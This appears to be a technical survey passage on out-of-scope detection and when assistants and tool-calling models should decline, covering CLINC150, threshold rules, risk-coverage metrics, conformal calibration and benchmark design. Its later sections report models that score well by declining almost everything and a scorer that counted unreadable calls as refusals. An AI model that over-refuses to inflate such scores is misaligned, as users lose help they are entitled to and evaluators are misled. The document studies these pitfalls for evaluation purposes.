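The closest existing practice is *out-of-scope detection*, in which an intent classifier identifies requests that match none of its intents. Researchers had often tested this with requests from another dataset or from a few intents left out of training, which can differ obviously from the supported ones. Larson and colleagues wanted out-of-scope requests that a user might make without knowing exactly what the assistant can do. Their dataset, now known as CLINC150, became a standard test.

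The researchers paid crowd workers to write requests as if to an assistant, and sorted them into 150 intents from ten areas such as banking, travel and cooking. Each intent has 100 requests for training, 20 for validation and 30 for testing. Some of the 1,200 out-of-scope requests were mistakes that workers had written for one of the intents but that didn't match any. Workers wrote the rest in response to prompts on other topics, taken from sites such as Quora and Wikipedia. Only about 69% of what they wrote for these prompts was out of scope, so the researchers had to check each request against all 150 intents.

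Larson and colleagues tried three ways of detecting these requests, each a counterpart of a NIL method. They trained an extra intent for everything out of scope, put a threshold on the classifier's top probability, or trained a separate classifier to sort requests into in scope and out of scope first. These are the results for BERT, a language model from Google that was usually the most accurate classifier on supported requests:

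| Method | In-scope accuracy | Out-of-scope recall |
|---|---|---|
| Extra intent, 100 out-of-scope examples | 96.9% | 40.3% |
| Extra intent, 250 out-of-scope examples | 96.7% | 59.2% |
| Threshold | 96.2% | 52.3% |
| Separate classifier, 250 out-of-scope examples | 94.4% | 46.5% |

Even with the best of these methods, BERT assigned about two in five out-of-scope requests to an intent. The open-source platform Rasa had the highest out-of-scope recall of any classifier, at 66.0%, with an in-scope accuracy of 90.9%.

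An extra intent for out-of-scope requests is hard to learn because its examples have little in common, unlike a hundred ways of asking for a bank balance. The ratio of in-scope to out-of-scope training examples also matters. When the researchers halved the number of in-scope examples and added no out-of-scope ones, Rasa's recall with the extra intent rose from 45% to 55%.

### Distances, boundaries and added examples

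Later methods mostly use an encoder to turn each request into an *embedding*, a list of numbers, so that requests with similar meanings lie close together. *Distance methods* reject a request that lies far from the training examples or in a region with few of them. One of these methods, KNNCL, first trains the encoder to bring requests with the same intent closer together.

*Boundary methods* draw a limit around each intent and reject whatever falls outside all the limits. Xu, Kang and Lü (2026), in *A Multi-cluster Boundary Learning Method*, divide each intent into two clusters, because people can phrase the same request in quite different ways. Each cluster has a radius:

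$$r = \mu + \lambda\sigma$$

Here $\mu$ is the average distance of the cluster's training examples from its centre, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of those distances, and $\lambda$ is the number of standard deviations the boundary extends beyond the average. If the average is 20 and the standard deviation is 2, a $\lambda$ of 0.5 gives a radius of 21, and the method rejects a request at a distance of 21.5 unless another cluster includes it. A $\lambda$ of 1 gives a radius of 22, so the method accepts the same request.

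The third approach is to *add training examples* of out-of-scope requests without paying people to write them. *DROID* (Rashwan, Zawbaa and colleagues, 2025) uses questions from an unrelated dataset and makes artificial examples by mixing the embeddings of two requests with different intents. A point between "transfer money" and "book a flight" probably belongs to neither intent, so training on it teaches the classifier to keep its intents apart. Adding more than a few hundred examples of each kind brought little further benefit.

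DROID also gives each request two embeddings, one from a general-purpose encoder and one from an encoder adapted to the kind of text that assistants receive. A small network combines them, and the system declines the request if the network's top probability is below 0.7. Replacing the adapted encoder with a generic one lowered the F1 for known intents from 0.91 to 0.66 on a set of banking requests with a quarter of the intents known.

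Both teams tested their methods by training on a quarter, half or three quarters of the intents and treating the rest as unknown. These are the F1 scores on CLINC150 with three quarters of the intents known, alongside those of DA-ADB, an older boundary method:

| Method | Known intents | Unknown requests |
|---|---|---|
| DA-ADB | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Xu and colleagues | 0.66 | 0.87 |
| DROID | 0.93 | 0.93 |

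Xu and colleagues' method scored one point higher on unknown requests but 22 points lower on known ones. They attribute the loss to the small models that choose an intent after the boundary check, and suggest replacing them. Better models would help only with requests that pass the check, and part of the loss may come from the check wrongly rejecting known requests.

DROID does better on both measures, but the comparison has weaknesses. The two papers give identical scores for most of the older methods even though they divided the data differently, so at least some of the scores being compared come from different tests. High scores for unknown requests can also be misleading. With a quarter of the intents known, 80% of DROID's test requests are unknown, so a system that rejected everything would get an F1 of 0.89, compared with DROID's 0.99. Results can also vary greatly between datasets.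 With a quarter of the intents known, KNNCL scored 0.94 for unknown requests on CLINC150 but only 0.15 on a set of programming questions.

These systems need little compute by the standards of language models. The boundary check uses an encoder with 22 million parameters. DROID trains only 1.6 million parameters, not counting its two encoders, which must also process every request.

### Language models as detectors

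A large language model can do the same job from a list of intents in its prompt, with no training examples. Rodrigues and Vas (2026), in *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?*, gave Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, the CLINC150 intents and the option of answering "out of scope". They compared it with RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, which they trained on the full dataset with 250 out-of-scope examples. Claude detected 85.6% of the out-of-scope requests and RoBERTa 58.1%, but RoBERTa was more accurate on supported requests, at 96.0% to Claude's 89.2%. Their published scores imply roughly these numbers of errors:

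| | RoBERTa | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Out-of-scope requests assigned to an intent, of 1,000 | 419 | 144 |
| Supported requests assigned to the wrong intent, of 4,500 | 170 | 330 |
| False rejections, of 4,500 | 10 | 160 |
| Median time per request | 2.4 ms | 981 ms |

Claude would have taken about 470 wrong actions and RoBERTa about 590. Claude's advantage depends on the share of requests that are out of scope, which was 18% in the test. At the same error rates, RoBERTa would take fewer wrong actions if that share were below about 11%. Claude cost $0.25 per thousand requests, while RoBERTa ran on the researchers' own hardware. Stronger models might make fewer errors on supported requests, but they would probably cost more.

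A system can use less compute by sending only uncertain requests to the larger model. In *Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing* (Zaera, Popa and colleagues, 2025), a small classifier handles each request first. If the request's embedding is unlike the training data, Llama 3.1 8B receives the classifier's top three intents and either picks one or answers "out of scope". The researchers fine-tuned Llama using only supported requests, and made negative examples by pairing these requests with three wrong intents. Entity-linking researchers make negative examples in a similar way, by removing the correct entry from a candidate list.

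On three public sets of requests from live chatbots, the average F1 was 0.72 when the researchers sent few requests to Llama and 0.76 when they sent either many or all of them. They don't report how much time or money they saved by sending only some requests. Routing also can't catch an out-of-scope request that looks familiar to the small classifier, because that request never reaches the larger model. On one of the public sets, routing missed between 4% and 30% of out-of-scope requests for this reason, depending on the threshold.

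Fine-tuning mattered more than routing. When Llama handled all user requests to the company's own assistant, fine-tuning raised out-of-scope recall from 40% to 70%. Precision stayed at about 51%, so nearly half of the requests the system rejected were ones it supported.

Castillo-López, de Chalendar and Semmar (2025), in *Intent Recognition and Out-of-Scope Detection using LLMs in Multi-party Conversations*, also shortened the list of intents given to the larger model. They kept only the most likely intents, enough for their BERT probabilities to add up to at least 0.85. With Llama 3 70B as the larger model, the average time per request fell from 4.0 to 2.2 seconds.

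Adding a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model to BERT had mixed effects on accuracy. In conversations with a hospital's receptionist robot, BERT alone had an F1 of 0.41 for out-of-scope requests. Adding DeepSeek lowered this to 0.33 with the full list of intents but raised it to 0.45 with the short list. In dialogue from television shows, adding DeepSeek with the short list lowered F1 from 0.49 to 0.29. BERT alone treats every uncertain request as out of scope, but DeepSeek can assign it to an intent, and here it apparently did so too often. The television dialogue is also hard to classify, and people scored only 0.63 on it.

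## Deciding how often to decline

Two of the systems in the last section decline when a probability falls below 0.7, and one of the entity linkers uses a threshold of 0.5. No single threshold suits every system, because the best one depends on how harmful a wrong action is compared with declining.

### Chow's rule

Suppose that a right action costs nothing, a wrong action costs $c_w$ and declining costs $c_r$. If the proposed action has a probability $p$ of being right, acting costs $(1-p)c_w$ on average. The system should therefore act only when

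$$(1-p)\,c_w \le c_r, \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad p \ge 1 - \frac{c_r}{c_w}$$

If a wrong action is 10 times as bad as declining, the threshold for acting is 0.9. It falls to 0.5 if a wrong action is only twice as bad, and rises to 0.99 if it is 100 times as bad. If declining is as bad as a wrong action, the threshold is zero and the system should always act.

Researchers call this Chow's rule, after Chi-Keung Chow, who first studied the problem in 1957 for machines that recognise characters. Chow's 1970 paper, *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, describes the best possible rule and how its error rate falls as it rejects more inputs.

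In the general form of the rule, the loss from a mistake can vary by action. The system picks the action with the lowest expected loss, and declines only if that loss exceeds $c_r$, the loss from declining. Suppose a user says "get rid of these emails", with a 55% chance of meaning delete and a 45% chance of meaning archive. If the loss is 20 for a wrong deletion, 1 for a wrong archiving and 1 for declining, the expected loss is 9 for deleting and 0.55 for archiving. The system should therefore archive the emails, even though the user more likely meant delete. Asking the user would be better still if the loss from asking is less than 0.55.

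Costs like these are often hard to put on one scale, since few designers could say how many needless refusals are as bad as one email to the wrong person. In *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) analyse two ways around this. A designer can limit the error rate and have the system act as often as possible within that limit, or set how often the system must act and minimise the error rate. They prove that both approaches lead to the same kind of rule as Chow's, a cutoff on the expected cost of acting. The designer still has to choose a number, but it can be a target such as "at most 5% wrong".

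Chow's rule is optimal only if $p$ is accurate. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that errors in the estimated probabilities make a single threshold suboptimal, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. For example, an assistant whose classifier is overconfident about calendar requests could use a higher threshold for calendar actions than for other actions.

### When there may be no right action

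The $p$ in Chow's rule is the probability that the proposed action fulfils the request. This can happen only if some supported action fits, so $p$ is a product:

$$P(\text{right}) = P(\text{some action fits}) \times P(\text{this action is right} \mid \text{some action fits})$$

Suppose a classifier gives its choice a 95% chance of being right, assuming one of its actions fits the request, but there is only a 60% chance that one does. The overall chance that the choice is right is 0.95 × 0.6 = 0.57, below the 0.9 threshold for acting. Acting has an expected loss of 4.3, compared with 1 for declining, so the system should decline despite the classifier's high confidence.

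Softmax estimates how likely the top action is to be right, assuming that some supported action matches, so it can rank requests in the wrong order. Suppose request A has a 57% chance of needing its top action, a 3% chance of needing another and a 40% chance of matching nothing. Request B has an 85% chance of needing its top action, a 15% chance of needing another and no chance of matching nothing. Softmax gives A's top action 0.95 (57/60) and B's 0.85. Acting on B is much safer, but any softmax threshold that accepts B also accepts A.

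Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023) proved in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* that this failure can be arbitrarily bad. In their simplest example, all the known classes are equally likely. With ten supported actions, softmax would give each one 0.1, whether the chance that the request is unmatched is 1% or 99%. They add that the highest raw score can also fail, because it lacks the same information about what unmatched inputs look like.

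Chow's rule charges $c_r$ for every refusal, but declining an unmatched request may cost nothing, since the system could not have fulfilled it anyway. Write $q$ for the probability that some action fits and $m$ for the probability that the proposed action is right if one does. Acting still costs $(1-qm)c_w$ on average, but declining now costs only $q\,c_r$. The system should act when

$$(1-qm)\,c_w \le q\,c_r, \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad q\left(m + \frac{c_r}{c_w}\right) \ge 1$$

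With $q = 0.6$, $m = 0.95$ and costs of 10 and 1, the left side is 0.63, so the system declines as before. The two rules can disagree when the costs are closer together. If a wrong action costs 2 and declining costs 1, Chow's threshold is 0.5, and the system acts because 0.57 is higher. Under the new rule the left side is 0.87, so the system declines. On average, acting would cost 0.86 and declining 0.6, because declining has a 40% chance of costing nothing.

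The right rule depends on what happens after a refusal. If the assistant just tells the user that it can't help, the new rule is reasonable. If it passes every declined request to a person, as the legal-discovery system does, even an unmatched request takes up that person's time, and Chow's original rule fits better.

*Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection* (Franc, Prusa and Paplham, 2023) derives a rule with separate penalties for declining a supported input, acting on an unmatched one and declining an unmatched one. Both rules above are special cases of it. In general, the best score for deciding whether to decline adds the expected penalty for choosing the wrong label to a term that grows with the odds that the input is unmatched. Those odds depend on how common unmatched inputs are and how much this input resembles them.

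A system therefore needs two estimates, as the paper's test on artificial data illustrates. The task was to accept at least 70% of supported inputs and at most 20% of unmatched ones, with as few errors as possible on the accepted supported inputs. A score for the risk of mislabelling could not meet both limits at any threshold. A score that measured how unusual an input was could meet them, with an error rate of 15.7%, and combining the two scores reduced that rate to 13.3%. The combination had an advantage because the test allowed any weighting of the two scores, whereas a real system would have to choose a weighting in advance.

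### Coverage and selective risk

El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, gave the field much of its present vocabulary. They describe a *selective classifier* as a pair of functions. One, $f$, chooses a label for the input $X$, and the other, $g$, is 1 if the system accepts that choice and 0 if it declines. Two numbers describe the result:

$$\text{coverage} = E[g(X)], \qquad \text{selective risk} = \frac{E[\ell(f(X),Y)\,g(X)]}{E[g(X)]}$$

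Here $E$ is an average over all inputs, $Y$ is the correct label and $\ell$ is the loss, which is 1 for a wrong choice and 0 for a right one. For an assistant, *coverage* is the share of requests it acts on, and *selective risk* is the share of those actions that are wrong.

Suppose an assistant receives 1,000 requests, of which 900 are supported and 100 are unmatched. It proposes an action for each one, and 810 of the proposals are right. A threshold then divides them as follows:

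| | Proposed | Acted on | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported request, right action | 810 | 720 | 90 |
| Supported request, wrong action | 90 | 36 | 54 |
| Unmatched request | 100 | 24 | 76 |
| Total | 1,000 | 780 | 220 |

The assistant acts on 780 of the 1,000 requests, so coverage is 78%. The threshold lowers selective risk from 19% (190 wrong actions out of 1,000) to 7.7% (60 out of 780). The assistant also declines 144 of the 900 supported requests, a false-rejection rate of 16%, though it would have taken a wrong action on 54 of those.

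Suppose a wrong action carries a penalty of 10, a false rejection 1 and declining an unmatched request 0. The total penalty is then 1,900 for a system that always acts and 744 for one that uses the score to decide when to decline. Of that 744, 600 comes from the 60 wrong actions and 144 from false rejections. But declining every request would give a total of 900, so most of the reduction comes from declining more often, regardless of the score. The score accounts for the remaining 156. Comparing only with the system that always acts would make the score look far more useful than it is.

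Papers also define selective risk differently. Franc, Prusa and Paplham count only supported inputs, which in this example would give 36 wrong actions out of 756, or 4.8%. That figure leaves out the 24 unmatched requests the assistant acted on.

A threshold can be in the wrong place even when selective risk is low. Suppose lowering it would let through 50 more requests: 40 with the right action, 8 supported ones with a wrong action and 2 unmatched ones. Selective risk would rise only slightly, to 8.4%. But the ten extra wrong actions would add 100 to the total penalty and the 48 fewer false rejections would remove only 48, so the total would rise to 796. A designer should therefore look at the requests just above and below the threshold, not at the average of everything the system accepts. Malagnino and colleagues did a similar calculation for their tool-call filter. When blocking a needed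 call was counted as equally bad as letting through an inappropriate one, stricter filtering stopped being worthwhile once the filter blocked about 4% to 5% of the needed calls.

### The risk-coverage curve

Each threshold gives one pair of coverage and selective risk, and plotting all the pairs gives the *risk-coverage curve*. In the example, the risk is 19% at full coverage and 7.7% at 78% coverage. Risk usually falls as the system declines more requests, though it can rise if the most confident choices include errors.

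The best possible curve comes from a score that ranks every right action above every wrong one. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) measures classifiers against this curve. If the system's accuracy without declining is $a$, a perfect score gives no errors at any coverage up to $a$, and an accuracy of $a/c$ at a higher coverage $c$. In the example, $a$ is 0.81, so a perfect score would make no errors at 78% coverage, where the actual score's accuracy is 7.7 percentage points lower. At 90% coverage, even a perfect score would have a selective risk of 10%, because there are only 810 right actions to accept.

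Rabanser and Papernot divide the shortfall into several sources: inputs whose correct label is inherently uncertain, a classifier too simple for the task, a confidence score that ranks inputs badly, chance variation in limited data, and a remainder that includes changes in the data after training. These sources have different remedies. For example, a better confidence score can't help much if the classifier rarely picks the right action.

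El-Yaniv and Wiener concentrated on the other end of the curve, where the system must never be wrong. They assumed that one rule in a known set labels every input correctly. The system keeps every rule that fits its training examples, and acts only when all those rules give the same answer. Suppose an assistant should set a timer for short durations and an alarm for long ones, but the boundary is unknown. If its examples show timers up to 10 minutes and alarms from 60 minutes, it acts on durations in those two ranges and declines anything in between. More examples narrow the gap. El-Yaniv and Wiener proved that no strategy with zero errors can have higher coverage than this one. With some infinite sets of rules, however, unfavourable data would force the system to decline everything.

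The proof doesn't cover unmatched requests, which have no correct label. "Play five minutes of jazz" contains a short duration, so every remaining rule would classify it as a request to set a timer. The assistant would then wrongly set one, even though the request was far from the uncertain range.

### Calibration and ranking

A score is *calibrated* if it matches how often the system is right. Among requests with a score of 0.8, for example, the proposed action should be right 80% of the time. The usual measure of how far a score is from this is the *expected calibration error*, or ECE. It sorts requests into bins by score, finds the gap between average score and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps:

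$$\text{ECE} = \sum_j \frac{n_j}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_j - \text{average score}_j\bigr|$$

Here $n_j$ is the number of requests in bin $j$ and $N$ is the total. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 requests have an average score of 0.95 and 170 of them get the right action, while the other 800 have an average score of 0.80 and 640 get the right action. The gaps between average score and accuracy are 0.10 and 0, so the ECE is 0.2 × 0.10, or 0.02. Unmatched requests have to count as errors, since otherwise the ECE measures calibration only on supported requests.

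A calibrated score can still be useless for deciding which requests to decline. If the assistant gave all 1,000 requests a score of 0.81, its ECE would be zero, because 81% of the actions are right. But no threshold could separate the right actions from the wrong ones, so the assistant would have to act on all the requests or decline them all. With penalties of 10 and 1, it should decline them all.

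A poorly calibrated score can still separate right actions from wrong ones. Suppose every right action scores 0.52 and every wrong one 0.51. The ECE is about 0.29, which is very poor, but a threshold of 0.515 would prevent every wrong action. The total cost would be only 90, for the 90 supported requests where the assistant had no right action to offer. With Chow's threshold of 0.9, the assistant would decline every request. *ShiftGuard* (2026) distinguishes whether scores "can be read as probabilities" from how well they rank.

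Most simple recalibration methods rescale the scores without reordering them. They could correct the score that separates 0.52 from 0.51, but not the one that is always 0.81. In Rabanser and Papernot's image and language tests, temperature scaling, which divides a classifier's raw scores by a constant before the softmax, improved calibration but barely changed the ranking. Only methods that used more information about each input improved the ranking. Recalibration is still useful when a designer calculates a threshold from the harm of each kind of error, because that calculation treats the score as a probability.

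ECE can also be low even when scores near the threshold are poorly calibrated. In *Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation*, Ding, Liu and colleagues (2019) trained an image classifier and grouped its scores into ten equal ranges. Between 0.9 and 1.0, the average score and the accuracy differed by only about two percentage points. But for images that scored between 0.90 and 0.91, the classifier was right only half the time. Most scores in the wider range were above 0.98, so those images dominated the average. A system with a threshold of 0.9 would act on the images that scored just above it. If the penalty is 10 for a wrong action and 1 for declining, acting on each of these images would incur an average penalty of 5, compared with 1 for declining.

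### Summarising the whole curve

Researchers often use a single number, AUROC, to compare confidence scores across all thresholds. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right action scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 0.5 for a random score and 1 for a perfect one. AUROC doesn't measure how often the system is right, so it can make a worse system look better. Ding and colleagues changed their image classifier's 300 least confident correct answers into errors. Accuracy fell from 95.3% to 92.3%, but AUROC rose from 0.937 to 0.981, because the new errors all had lower scores than the remaining correct answers.

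They recommended the area under the risk-coverage curve, or AURC, which did get worse when they added the errors. It is the average selective risk over all levels of coverage:

$$\text{AURC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} R_k$$

Here $R_k$ is the share of errors among the $k$ requests with the highest scores, and a lower AURC is better. Researchers still use AURC, and *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) applies it to language models.

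AURC has its own flaw, which is that it gives errors near the top of the ranking a lot of weight. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) identified this in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*. Such an error counts in almost every $R_k$, and it counts most when $k$ is small. If the highest-scoring action is wrong, selective risk starts at 100%, and it is still 50% after one right action. Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2025) derived the exact weight in *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve*. An error's weight is $-\ln(1-G)$, where $G$ is the share of requests that score no higher than it does. This is about 0.7 for an error in the middle of the ranking and 4.6 for one at the 99th percentile.

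Traub and colleagues propose replacing selective risk with *generalised risk*, which divides the number of wrong actions by all requests, including the declined ones. In the 1,000-request example this is 60 out of 1,000, or 6%. The average over all levels of coverage is the area under the generalised risk-coverage curve, or AUGRC:

$$\text{AUGRC} = (1-\text{AUROC})\cdot a\,(1-a) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-a)^2$$

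Here $a$ is again the accuracy without declining. The formula comes from picking two requests at random and using the score of one as the threshold for the other. AUGRC is the chance that the other request has a wrong action and scores above the threshold. The first term covers the case where the request that sets the threshold has a right action but the other request, with a wrong action, scores higher. The second covers the case where both actions are wrong, and the other request has an even chance of scoring higher.

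The difference between the measures shows up with only ten requests. In this table, rank 1 is the highest score:

| System | Ranks of the wrong actions | Accuracy | AUROC | AURC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 and 10 | 80% | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| B | 5 and 6 | 80% | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| C | 4, 5 and 6 | 70% | 0.43 | 0.26 | 0.17 |

System C is less accurate than A and ranks its actions worse, but has a better AURC because A's most confident action is wrong. A has a better AUGRC than C and the same AUGRC as B.

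This also happens with real data. Traub and colleagues compared two confidence scores on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, and the one with lower accuracy and worse ranking got the better AURC. The cause was a few confident errors on photographs that were ambiguous or mislabelled. Across six datasets and 13 confidence scores, switching from AURC to AUGRC changed which scores were in the top three on five of the datasets.

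AUGRC is also easier to interpret. If the assistant in the 1,000-request example had an AUROC of 0.85, its AUGRC would be 0.041, meaning that it would act wrongly on 4.1% of the requests it receives, averaged over all levels of coverage. A perfect ranking would give 1.8% and a random one 9.5%.

AURC gives extra weight to confident errors, which a designer might reasonably care about most because no practical threshold would stop them. But it does so by averaging in thresholds so strict that the system hardly ever acts. Reporting the errors at the threshold the system will use is more direct. Malagnino and colleagues make a similar choice when they compare filters that each block 5% of needed calls, since AUROC also covers blocking rates far higher than they would use.

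Neither area reflects how harmful each error is, unless the researcher includes this in the loss. Two assistants could make errors at the same ranks, one by playing the wrong song and the other by sending money to the wrong person. *UtilityBench* (2026) proves that no measure based only on the risk-coverage curve can tell such systems apart, and that AURC can even give a better score to the system that does more harm.

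Some systems use one score for whether any action fits and another for which action is right. Many pairs of thresholds can give the same coverage with different risks. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) extends AURC to this case by taking the lowest risk at each level of coverage. The result can never be worse than the ordinary AURC, partly because it picks the best pair after seeing the answers. It describes what the two scores could achieve, which a real system may not reach because it has to choose its thresholds beforehand.

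### A threshold that limits false rejections

A designer can use *split conformal calibration* to set a threshold with a guaranteed limit on false rejections, without collecting any unmatched requests.

Suppose a designer wants to reject at most 5% of supported requests. The steps are:

1. Set aside 399 supported requests that played no part in training the system.
2. Calculate the confidence score for each one.
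3. Use the 20th lowest score as the threshold, and decline any new request that scores below it.

To see why this works, add one new supported request to the 399. If it is no different in kind from the others, its score is equally likely to take any of the 400 places in the ranking. The system declines it only if it is among the lowest 20, and the chance of that is at most 20 in 400, or 5%. In general, if the threshold is the $j$th lowest of $n$ scores, then

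$$P(\text{decline} \mid \text{supported}) \le \frac{j}{n+1}$$

This holds for any score, even a badly calibrated one. A limit of 5% requires at least 19 held-out requests, because with only 18, even setting the cutoff at the lowest score gives a limit of 1 in 19, or 5.3%.

The limit holds on average across possible sets of held-out requests. With 399 independent requests, the false-rejection rate for a particular threshold would usually be between about 3% and 7%. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) derives stricter bounds that hold for many thresholds at once, so a designer can adjust the threshold after looking at the data.

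The argument depends on *exchangeability*, which means that the old and new scores are equally likely to appear in any order. Independent requests from the same source satisfy this, although *Pause and Reflect* (2026) notes that independence isn't strictly necessary. The condition fails if crowd workers wrote the held-out requests and real users phrase theirs differently. It also fails if the designer has already tuned the system on the held-out requests, because those requests would then tend to score higher than new ones.

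Malagnino and colleagues saw a mild version of this. They set thresholds on 209 to 383 calls per model, which gave theoretical limits of 5.0% to 5.4% on the share of needed calls blocked. On new requests, a threshold on entropy blocked an average of 7.5% of needed calls across the models. They attribute the excess to how they divided the data. They kept closely related requests together, so the new requests came from different sources than the ones used to set the thresholds. That division is closer to real use than a random one, which could put near-copies of the same request on both sides.

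The guarantee does not limit wrong actions, because the method never uses an unmatched request. A random score would satisfy it as well as any other. With a random score, the system would decline about 5% of supported requests, as promised, but it would also decline only about 5% of unmatched ones and act on the rest. *Beyond Validity* (2026) makes the same distinction for anomaly detection, where the false alarm limit is guaranteed but the number of anomalies caught depends on how well the score separates them. The guarantee also does not limit how often the system picks the wrong action for a supported request, since it controls only how often the system declines.

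Even when an assistant has a low rate of false rejections, a large share of its refusals can be mistaken. In the 1,000-request example, the assistant declines 16% of supported requests, but these make up 144 of its 220 refusals, or 65%. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, describe a way to limit this share instead. The method sets the cutoff from a whole batch of inputs, so it suits a team reviewing a day's requests better than an assistant that must answer each one immediately.

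To limit wrong actions, the designer needs labelled requests of every kind, including unmatched ones, in the proportions the system will meet. A related method, *conformal risk control*, can then set the threshold. With 999 such requests and a limit of 6%, the designer picks the lowest threshold at which the system would have acted wrongly on at most 59 of them, since (59 + 1)/1,000 is 6%. *Pause and Reflect* uses this method to limit confident errors in a language model's reasoning, and notes that a system could meet the limit by always declining. The limit applies to wrong actions as a share of all requests. In the 1,000-request example, wrong actions make up 6% of requests but 7.7% of the actions the assistant takes. The limit would no longer hold if unmatched requests became more common or harder to recognise than those in the sample.

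## Building a test that includes near misses

A designer needs labelled requests to set a threshold or compare two systems, and the results depend heavily on which unmatched requests are included. An assistant that can only give weather forecasts will probably decline a request to book a haircut. It is more likely to make a mistake on a *near miss*, an unmatched request that closely resembles one the system could fulfil, such as a question about last Tuesday's weather.

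### From an action list to a scored test

The designer first lists each action the system supports, what it does, the values it needs and which other actions the system may combine it with. If an assistant can create calendar events but not change or delete them, "Move my dentist appointment to Friday" is unmatched. If it can also delete events and may combine the two actions, it could delete the appointment and create a new one on Friday, so the same request is supported. Because the labels "supported" and "unmatched" depend on the action list, the designer should store the version used for labeling with the test.

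The next step is to collect supported requests, with several wordings for each action, including some that share no words with its description. Real users' requests are best, but a new system has none, so people have to write them. The same people should write the supported and unmatched requests under similar instructions, because otherwise differences in style can reveal which requests are supported. In Lee's test of device actions, request length alone separated the two fairly well.

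Some of the unmatched requests should be unrelated to every action, since users send those too. The simplest way to produce near misses is to take a supported request and remove the tool it needs. ToolBeHonest, a benchmark that Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) describe in *Small agents should know what their tools do*, does this and also includes tools that fall short of what the task requires. When a tool is removed, the same request is supported with the original tool list and unmatched with the shortened one, so a system can't get both cases right by learning which wordings to decline.

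A designer can also search for misleading tools. *Enabling Extensible Embodied Capabilities with Tools* (2026) uses an embedding model to find the tools whose descriptions are most similar to the right one, then discards any that could also do the task. Its tests keep the right tool on the list, but leaving it out would turn the request into a near miss. *ToolChoiceConfusion* (2026) lists useful kinds of tools to include: one that does a related job (`create_event` when the user wants to update an event), a near-duplicate (`search_emails` and `search_email_ids`), one that needs information the system doesn't have yet, and a risky one such as `delete_file`.

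At least two people should then check each label by reading the request against the whole action list and deciding, without seeing the system's answer, whether any action or permitted combination would fulfil it. The writer's intention is an unreliable basis for the label. Larson and colleagues found that many of the requests they had meant to be out of scope were in scope.

Automatic scoring needs checking as well. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026), three experts reviewed 496 tasks from four tool-calling benchmarks and disagreed with the official result on 92 of them (18.5%). The review took 89 hours, about 11 minutes per task. Most of that time presumably went into reading full records of what the agents did, so labelling a single request should be quicker.

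The designer should score supported and unmatched requests together, because a system that always declines gets full marks on the unmatched ones. Suppose a test has 300 supported requests, 100 unrelated ones and 100 near misses. This is the share that each of three systems might handle correctly:

| System | Supported | Unrelated | Near misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always declines | 0% | 100% | 100% |
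| Always acts | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Declines on a score | 85% | 98% | 65% |

Averaging the last two columns would give the third system 81.5% and hide its weakness on near misses. The 65% has a margin of error of about nine percentage points either way, because the test includes only 100 near misses.

The mix of requests in the test also differs from the mix in real use. If the third system takes a wrong action on 5% of supported requests and declines another 10%, it acts wrongly on 52 of the 500 test requests, or 10.4%. If real traffic were 90% supported requests, 8% unrelated ones and 2% near misses, it would act wrongly on about 5.4% of requests. A test needs a much larger share of near misses than real traffic has to measure them well, so the designer has to reweight the results to match real use.

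Real models can come close to always declining. *HobbyLM* (2026) describes a 500-million-parameter model that correctly withheld a call on only 15.3% of unmatched requests. Training it only on records of multi-step conversations raised this to 95.3%, but its accuracy on requests that needed a single call fell from 22.7% to zero. Its developers ended up forcing a call whenever the user supplies tools. *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) similarly reported very good scores for models that could hardly call tools at all.

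### The Berkeley leaderboard's irrelevance category

The most widely used test of this ability is part of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, or BFCL. Patil, Mao and colleagues built the benchmark from functions and requests that experts selected or users contributed (*The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, 2025). Its irrelevance category has 240 requests, and a "live" version based on users' contributions has 884, according to EvalScope's *bfcl v4*, a guide to software that runs the benchmark.

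Each of the 240 requests comes with a single function that can't fulfil it, and the model passes if it makes no call. A model trained for *Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents* (2026) failed on a request about traffic laws in Texas by calling `lawsuit_search`. That model made 17 such errors, and in every one the function's name or parameters overlapped with the request.

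Ye, Aichberger and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling*, point out that a model can get a perfect score by refusing everything. The eight models they ran, of up to 12 billion parameters, wrongly made a call on 37 to 215 of the 240 requests (15% to 90%). In more recent runs by other researchers, reported in *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), Qwen3-8B scored 91.5%, Llama 3.1 8B 79.0% and Mistral 7B 46.0%. Llama and Mistral wrote correct calls almost equally often (55.5% and 54.5%), so a test of calling alone would have missed the difference between them. These models are too small to show how the best systems of late 2026 would do.

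A fourth model scored 97.5%, but only because the scoring software couldn't read the format of its calls and counted them as correct refusals. Test designers should therefore record unreadable calls as a separate outcome and check a sample of the apparent refusals by hand.

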